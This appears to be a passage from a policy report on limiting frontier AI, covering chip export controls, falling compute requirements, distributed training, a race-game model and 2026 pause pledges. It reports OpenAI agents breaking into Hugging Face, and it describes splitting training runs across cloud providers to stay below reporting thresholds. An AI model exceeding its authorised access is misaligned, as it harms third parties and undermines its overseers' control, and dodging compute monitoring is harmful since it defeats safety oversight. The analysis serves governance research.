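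AI chips have far more lawful uses than highly enriched uranium, which has very few, mainly in research reactors and naval propulsion. An unexplained stock of highly enriched uranium is therefore suspicious in itself. Uranium's enrichment level also helps show what it is for, since power reactors typically use uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons use about 90%. Hospitals, banks and film studios all have ordinary reasons to use AI chips, and a chip looks the same after training a dangerous model as it does after recommending films.

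Model weights also differ from enriched uranium because they can be copied. Someone who steals them can make any number of copies, and the owner still has the originals. Once the weights have spread, controls on chips can only limit how many copies people run and how fast, whereas controls on uranium remain useful even after a bomb design has leaked.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

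### Export controls as a trial of denial

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the main real-world test of whether a government can withhold computing power. Because one rival imposed them on another, they are weaker evidence of how a limit both countries accepted would work.

The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce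 Department.

In January 2026, BIS loosened its rules on exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case, whereas before it presumed it would refuse them. Federal Register (2026) lists the conditions. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a given product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen its remote users. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

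Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Beijing then restricted imports, partly to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but didn't explain why.

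An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more than seven times the estimated capacity of the Horinger site. In this case, the Chinese government kept out chips that the American government was willing to let in, so China's chip shortage doesn't reflect the effect of American controls alone.

Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. Older controls applied to shipping a chip but not clearly to using one remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its new rule should stop remote computing from undermining the existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other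 restricted countries. Linked data centres count together. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops.

Before November, exporting advanced chips to about 40 countries required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will reach unauthorised users. Customers headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

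Illegal diversions are much harder to count than licensed sales because the people who know the numbers have good reason to hide them. The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports suspicions that the company diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of the controls, but one suspected case isn't enough to establish the total diverted to China.

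The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. But these patterns can't show which country the chips were in or whether anyone broke the law, since the developers may have rented them abroad. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

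### Whether the controls slowed China or hastened its chip industry

The case that controls have slowed China rests mostly on hardware. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

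*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies also behave as if the restrictions hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

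The opposing view is that the US gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips by making the supply of American ones unreliable. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Beijing's decision to restrict H200 imports fits this account, because it protects Huawei's market even though Chinese developers are short of chips. But China had been working on its own chips for years before the AI boom, as Hugging Face also points out, so export controls may have sped up this effort but didn't start it.

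Some claims about Chinese progress come from people with a commercial interest in them. In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If true, it shows that large models can be trained on Chinese chips, but not that doing so is cheap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

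Comparing the best Chinese and American models doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either. A developer with fewer chips can partly compensate with better methods, and if it has been renting foreign chips, its models reflect computing power that the controls failed to block. A small gap between models could therefore mean that chips matter less than expected or that the controls didn't fully block access to them, and better enforcement could fix only the second problem.

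The two readings of the controls can both be true because they concern different periods. The hardware figures suggest that China will be short of advanced chips for at least the next two years, whatever its companies announce. Over a longer period, each restriction makes a domestic supply chain more valuable to Beijing. In the long term, Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to make up for its older manufacturing processes, and Epoch AI expects the first AI chip built this way in 2030. If that effort succeeds, the US and its allies alone will no longer be able to deny China advanced chips, and any worldwide limit on training will require Beijing to control its own chipmakers.

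## How the cost barrier weakens

High prices and export controls limit how many chips developers can get, but not how much they can do with each one. Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability (a rise in algorithmic efficiency), so a compute threshold in a law or treaty gets weaker unless someone keeps lowering it.

### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

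Suppose a capability takes $C$ FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years it is

$$C(t)=\frac{C}{r^{t}}$$

The requirement therefore falls a hundredfold in $\ln 100/\ln r$ years. For a capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today:

| Yearly reduction ($r$) | Years until $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

At $2 per chip-hour and the useful speed assumed in the earlier illustration, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about $140 million. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the cap in one proposed worldwide agreement, costs $1.4 million. A cluster of 750 chips, about the size at which the November 2026 US rule starts to apply, could finish the smaller run in 39 days.

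Cheaper chips make the cost fall faster. If $r$ is 3 and chip performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the dollar cost of a capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, reaching a hundredth of its starting level in 3.1 years instead of 4.2.

### Why the estimates differ

The most cited estimate of $r$ is 3, which Ho and colleagues (2024) derived from language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts $r$ between 16 and 60 for 2023 to 2025. That paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to frontier AI development.

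These two analyses partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues considered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI measured how much less compute other developers need once one developer has reached a capability. The others can train on the first developer's outputs, and they know the capability is achievable.

MIRI took a score on a general index of AI ability, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line through them. Across twelve scores, the compute needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of between 2 and 30,000. The highest figure comes from six models released within seven months, and the lowest from two models released about a month apart. The median was 16, and an average using MIRI's subjective weights was 57. MIRI expected the compute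 needed to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A critic commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models drove the result, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44× and kept the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method unreliable and warned that such scores exaggerate catch-up, but predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

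Poor data adds to the disagreement. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and models usually master a benchmark before it can show a long trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a reanalysis with newer data gives the threefold estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The threefold estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill criticised this assumption and argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's reviewer, a co-author of the threefold estimate, now guesses a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

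Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead tracked the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that they found efficiency improving about threefold a year after restricting the data to open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This rate is close to the estimate from pretraining, but it measures the cost of running models, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run does not necessarily make it cheaper to train.

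Most of these figures also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges that assumption with experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP, but 26 times less at $3\times10^{16}$. Extrapolated to frontier scale, this and other improvements add up to an efficiency gain of about 2.1 times a year, and 88% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from changes that help more at larger scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the gain from changes that help equally at every scale was only about 2.6 times from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year.

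This striking result comes from small experiments. The largest used about $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects explain a large share of recent progress.

The two explanations have different implications for governance. If most gains appear only at scale, a developer with a small cluster benefits little from new methods, and a compute cap would slow the progress that weakens the cap. If better data accounts for most of the gains, small developers can benefit more, and a cap would quickly go out of date. At the rate Epoch AI's reviewer considers most likely, tenfold a year, the drop from $10^{26}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP takes two years.

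### Whether small developers catch up

Greater efficiency also helps the companies that are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this by writing a system's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ spent on training it:

$$p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $f_h$ converts money into compute and $f_a$ converts compute into performance. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given amount of money also buys better performance (the performance effect), which the largest investor uses to reach a new capability first. A mid-sized company reaches it later and an individual later still, by which time the largest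 investor has moved further ahead.

Dangerous capabilities should also usually appear first at a few large developers, which regulators can oversee, and then spread. The delay gives people time to prepare. For example, a leading developer could use its best model to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works where attack is much easier than defence. In biology, even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model.

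The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers have the same methods, and that they use only the AI models they train themselves. But the leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap. Published or stolen weights narrow it, because whoever obtains them avoids the cost of training.

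The gap also closes if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer do noticeably better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are approaching a ceiling of this kind. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts from the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8). A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, depends on its training compute:

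$$L(C)=1070\,C^{-0.155}+1.7$$

However much compute a developer uses, the loss never falls below 1.7. If $C_0$ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the meek developer's extra loss after $t$ years is

$$1070\left[(3.92^{t}C_0)^{-0.155}-(14.0^{t}C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

where 3.92 is the product of the two shared growth factors and 14.0 also includes the leader's growing budget. With $C_0=10^{20}$ FLOP, the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the leader is spending about $340 million on a run, 340,000 times the meek developer's budget, for a small and shrinking advantage.

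Pilz and colleagues accept that a ceiling would let others catch up, so the disagreement is over whether one is close enough to matter. Low loss on human text is only an indirect measure of ability. Gundlach and colleagues translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and still find convergence. However, the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

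They are also unsure whether their model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because these systems no longer imitate a fixed body of human text. That leaves the model largely unable to cover open-ended AI, which is supposed to keep producing things that are not in its original data. In direct competition, a tiny difference in skill can also decide who wins.

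The evidence doesn't settle whether models on a fixed budget are catching up with the leader. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) to run, the best had moved closer to the overall leader on a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. For models with a fixed training budget, the gap looked constant or even growing, but the researchers had to use model size as a rough substitute for compute.

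A better test would compare models trained on a fixed budget with frontier models over several years, on long tasks and in direct contests. It would also count the compute behind any larger model that the fixed-budget models learned from. If the gap narrowed under these conditions, the meek-models argument would be much stronger. Convergence on exams that every good model passes would be weak evidence, because those exams can't show further differences once models score near the maximum.

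The dispute matters less for a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, because under both models small developers eventually reach that level. The models differ on whether the leaders will still be far enough ahead to help defend against those developers.

### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

A developer who can obtain finished weights does not need to wait for training to become affordable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which can be copied over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A server with eight recent AI chips can hold them in memory and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year.

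One server can handle only a limited number of requests, so running a model for millions of people, or running thousands of copies as agents, still takes a large cluster. For this reason, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing a model's weights is not the same as spreading its capabilities on a large scale. But the cost is small for a project that needs only a few copies.

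Developers can also copy much of a model's ability without copying its weights, by training a smaller model on its outputs. This is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's measured performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute that went into the larger model, so it is suitable for estimating how much compute a follower needs, but it overstates the fall in compute needed to reach a capability for the first time.

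Distillation makes followers partly dependent on leaders, because it brings a small model closer to what a large one can already do but doesn't push the frontier forward. A halt to frontier training would therefore deprive followers of better models to learn from, though they could still distill existing ones. Distillation can't account for all of the measured progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its data and still estimates efficiency gains of four to five times a year from two families of Llama models, although the intervals run from 1 or 2 up to 10.

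By mid-2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, the smallest gap so far, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. The lag may be longer on difficult work than on general benchmarks. Still, anyone content with a model slightly behind the frontier can avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train one. This option depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, outsiders would need their own way to train large models, and some are trying to do it over the internet.

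### Training on scattered machines

A standard way to train a large model is to put copies of it on many groups of chips and give each group different data. At every step, each group computes changes to the weights, and then all the groups must exchange and average those changes so that their copies stay identical. For a model with 72 billion parameters, stored at four bytes each, one set of changes is 288 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 38 minutes, and training takes many thousands of steps. Inside a data centre, special networking equipment makes the exchange fast enough.

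DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces how often groups of machines exchange data. Each group trains on its own for many steps, then sends only the difference between its new weights and its old ones. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut synchronisation by a factor of up to 500.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a version called SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. The run was the largest of its kind at the time, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges. For every block of 4,096 numbers, the software sent only the 64 largest changes, each rounded to two bits. It kept whatever it had not sent and added it to the next round, so most of the information arrived eventually. This shrank each exchange by a factor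 of more than 146, to about 2 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, scoring 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models also differ in data and methods, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. The scores do show that a model trained this way can match a good centrally trained model from 2023.

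It remains a long way from the frontier. The usual approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token, and Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

$$6\times(72\times10^{9})\times(1.1\times10^{12})\approx4.8\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about a thousandth of the largest known training run. Participants were expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each, which puts the run well beyond hobbyists. *Agora* (2026), a separate project by the company Pluralis Research, used mostly consumer graphics cards. Its 330 machines took 40 days to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. That took about $2.6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the largest run. Each participant held only one section of the model, so nobody ever had all the weights.

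Even an open training run can have points where someone could intervene. In the Covenant-72B run, participants uploaded their changes to the model to storage provided by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator decided which contributions to use. Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for community training with no central coordinator, and they noted in 2025 that no project had fully achieved this. They use "distributed" for one organisation training across its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

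Large companies benefit from the same methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presents Google DeepMind's version, designed for training across distant data centres. It divides the chips into islands that don't wait for one another, so a hardware failure on one island doesn't stop the others. Across eight data centres, it needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept training efficiency at 88%, compared with 27% for the standard method. Google could use this to combine sites that are each short of electricity.

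Distributed training therefore reduces the visibility of clusters more than it lowers the cost barrier. It doesn't reduce the number of operations a training run needs. To complete the largest known run in nine months, a developer would need 50,000 chips. Splitting them into sites of 750 would create about 67 sites, but the developer would still have to pay for all the chips.

Hiding a smaller run is more realistic. A developer could split the work between several cloud companies so that none of them sees a run large enough to report, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Regulators might try to detect this by looking for regular bursts of data between sites, but one internet-wide run in 2024 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could wait longer or vary the timing. Detection would also depend on rival cloud companies sharing information about their customers.

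### Open-ended search on a smaller budget

Inference is the main cost of an open-ended project that starts from an already trained model, whether the project adds tools and memory or generates many candidate solutions and builds on the best.

In Epoch AI's collection of estimates, a single improvement made after pretraining usually raises performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A $10^{24}$ FLOP model with one such improvement could therefore perform like a model trained with $5\times10^{24}$ to $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much as they would have from ten times more training compute.

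A small research group can afford to search for better AI agents without training a new model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, has it propose a change to its own code, tests the result on programming problems and adds working versions to the archive. The underlying language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Newer models have since passed 50% with simpler software around them, so the search was no substitute for a better model.

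Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar search to algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, and a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google DeepMind did not publish the price of a run, but reported that thousands of model outputs could be enough, far fewer than FunSearch needed. The scheduling rule is worth most to a company with as many machines as Google, which is another example of the performance effect. AlphaEvolve works only where a program can check the answer, so its cost is weak evidence about the cost of open-ended work that requires slow experiments or human judgement.

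Inference may still become expensive enough to restrict who can run such systems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the argument that harder tasks require longer outputs, and that this expense recurs with every new task. A company can spread its training costs over millions of customers, but a search that runs for a year adds inference costs the whole time. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, so a search that only a large company can afford this year could be within a university's budget a few years later.

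Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that developers can trade training compute for inference compute, for example by halving the first and doubling the second without changing performance. If that held over a wide range, a cap on training would push developers towards longer searches, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use of a model. Barnett notes, however, that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, the search may only be possible on large clusters that governments already monitor. The cheap searches published so far don't show at what point a search would need such a cluster.

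### Which changes governments could reverse

Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how reversible each would be. The ratings that bear on the cost barrier and on attempts to enforce a limit are:

| Change | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible to reverse |
| New methods and inference scaling | Almost impossible |
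| Development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Distributed training | Difficult |
| Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production | Difficult |
| Ways to defeat hardware monitoring | Reversible |
| States refusing international verification | Reversible |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but there are good reasons for the pattern. Governments can change their policies and engineers can repair monitoring equipment, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method. Once a dangerous model exists, no known technique lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett counts models that could speed up AI research as dangerous, because they could lead to something worse without another large training run.

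Distributed training gets a milder rating because governments could respond to it. They could restrict the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each response would bring more ordinary computer owners under supervision. Lost chips may become less of a problem than their rating implies, since they wear out and fall behind newer ones. But if the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, an old chip can become more useful for that capability even as it falls behind the frontier.

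Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He recommends tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing monitoring technology now, without yet imposing a halt. A government unsure whether a halt is needed could still accept these steps to keep the option open. They would not stop algorithmic progress, though. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research for a restraint to last more than a few months, which means supervising people and ideas as well as machines.

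## Whether a few powerful owners are easier to govern

Only about ten companies can pay for frontier training, few enough for all of them to meet in one room. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies met President Trump to sign a safety pact. Having few developers also makes inspection easier. A government could keep a resident team of inspectors at every frontier developer for what a small agency costs, but it could not realistically do so with ten thousand developers.

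Liability is also easier to enforce when only a handful of companies could have built a harmful system, because a court has a good chance of identifying the right one and that company can probably afford damages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough by itself. A company cannot pay more than it owns, however large the harm.

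The companies that can afford frontier training are also the hardest to regulate, because they help write their own rules. In June 2026, OpenAI published *a blueprint for a federal framework*, its proposal for federal regulation of companies like itself. That same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two months later, the largest AI companies met officials at the White House to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. The result was a voluntary framework that officials kept private, which annoyed smaller labs, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. To write sensible rules for frontier models, officials need to talk to the people who build them. But if only the companies they consult know the rules, nobody else can check whether the rules favour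 those companies.

Governments also treat leading AI companies as national assets. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so a president who forces a slowdown risks a crash. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, took both reactions as a sign that the slowdown wouldn't happen.

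### A race between two developers

Rivalry makes all of this worse, because a developer may be willing to slow down only if the others do. A small game shows when that willingness is enough. Two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race. Let $p$ be the chance, as they believe it, that a race ends in a disaster costing each of them 10 units. The first entry in each cell is A's payoff:

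| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | $3,\ 3$ | $-10p,\ 4-10p$ |
| A races | $4-10p,\ -10p$ | $1-10p,\ 1-10p$ |

If $p$ is zero, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

Now suppose the developers take disaster seriously. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and $4-10p$ by racing. A prefers to hold back when

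$$3>4-10p,\quad\text{that is, } p>0.1$$

Above that level, mutual restraint is stable, since neither developer gains by breaking it alone. But if B races, A gets $-10p$ by holding back and $1-10p$ by racing. A faces the same danger either way, so racing is better by one unit at every value of $p$. Mutual racing is therefore stable too. At $p=0.5$, each developer expects $-4$ when both race, but would do worse by stopping alone.

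What A does therefore depends on what A expects of B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is the better choice when

$$3q-10p(1-q)>q(4-10p)+(1-q)(1-10p)$$

which simplifies to $q>1/(10p)$. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 20% needs to be more than 50% sure of its rival. At a 50% chance of disaster, 20% confidence is enough. At 10%, even certainty only makes the two choices equal.

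The formula also gives the best argument for having few developers. Suppose there are $n$ developers, each rival decides independently, and one racer is enough to create the danger. The condition becomes $q^{\,n-1}>1/(10p)$. At $p=0.2$, a developer with one rival needs to be more than 50% confident that the rival won't race. With four rivals it needs about 84% confidence in each, and with nine rivals about 93%.

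Even two developers can fail to hold back if they disagree about $p$. If B believes $p$ is only 5%, B will race whatever A does. A should then race as well, even if A is convinced that $p$ is 50%. A penalty works better than persuasion here because a reliable fine of more than one unit for racing makes restraint the better choice for both, whatever they believe about disaster or each other.

Real companies choose again every month and can see some of what their rivals are doing, so they have more chances to build trust than players in the game. They can also slow down a little, while the game has only two options. And the game treats one racer as being as dangerous as two, so it leaves out the slight reduction in risk when one developer holds back alone.

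### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. The company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The game predicts that a company will make its promise to pause conditional in this way if it expects its rivals to race.

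OpenAI has paused training without asking anything of its rivals in return. In July, Altman said the company had to stop training because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. After further incidents, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press. But OpenAI was dealing with its own security failures, so these pauses are weak evidence that it would give up a competitive advantage to make the whole industry safer.

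Employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and they acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down alone.

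Amodei proposed something more definite in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that early calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He thought that an extra year or two would now be well worth having. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
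2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, while the other two depend on rivals and governments. In the game, evaluators don't change the payoffs, but they can raise $q$ by giving rivals a reason to believe a company's claims about itself. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the call to pace frontier development, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers would do little about an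 open-ended system that its developer runs internally.

Since October, Anthropic has gone furthest in slowing its own work. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

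In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to make such steps law. Developers would have to assess risks before training, submit to outside testing, admit evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by at most 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller because companies could keep using older models for research during the wait.

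Rivals have not clearly followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November before pausing further general releases of frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept launching frontier models after their autumn pledges, explaining that they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but thezvi reports that the labs are not giving them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

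Anthropic's delay is real unilateral restraint, but it is modest, easy to reverse, and came from a company in a strong position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone, since his answer would separate his worry about China from his confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely.

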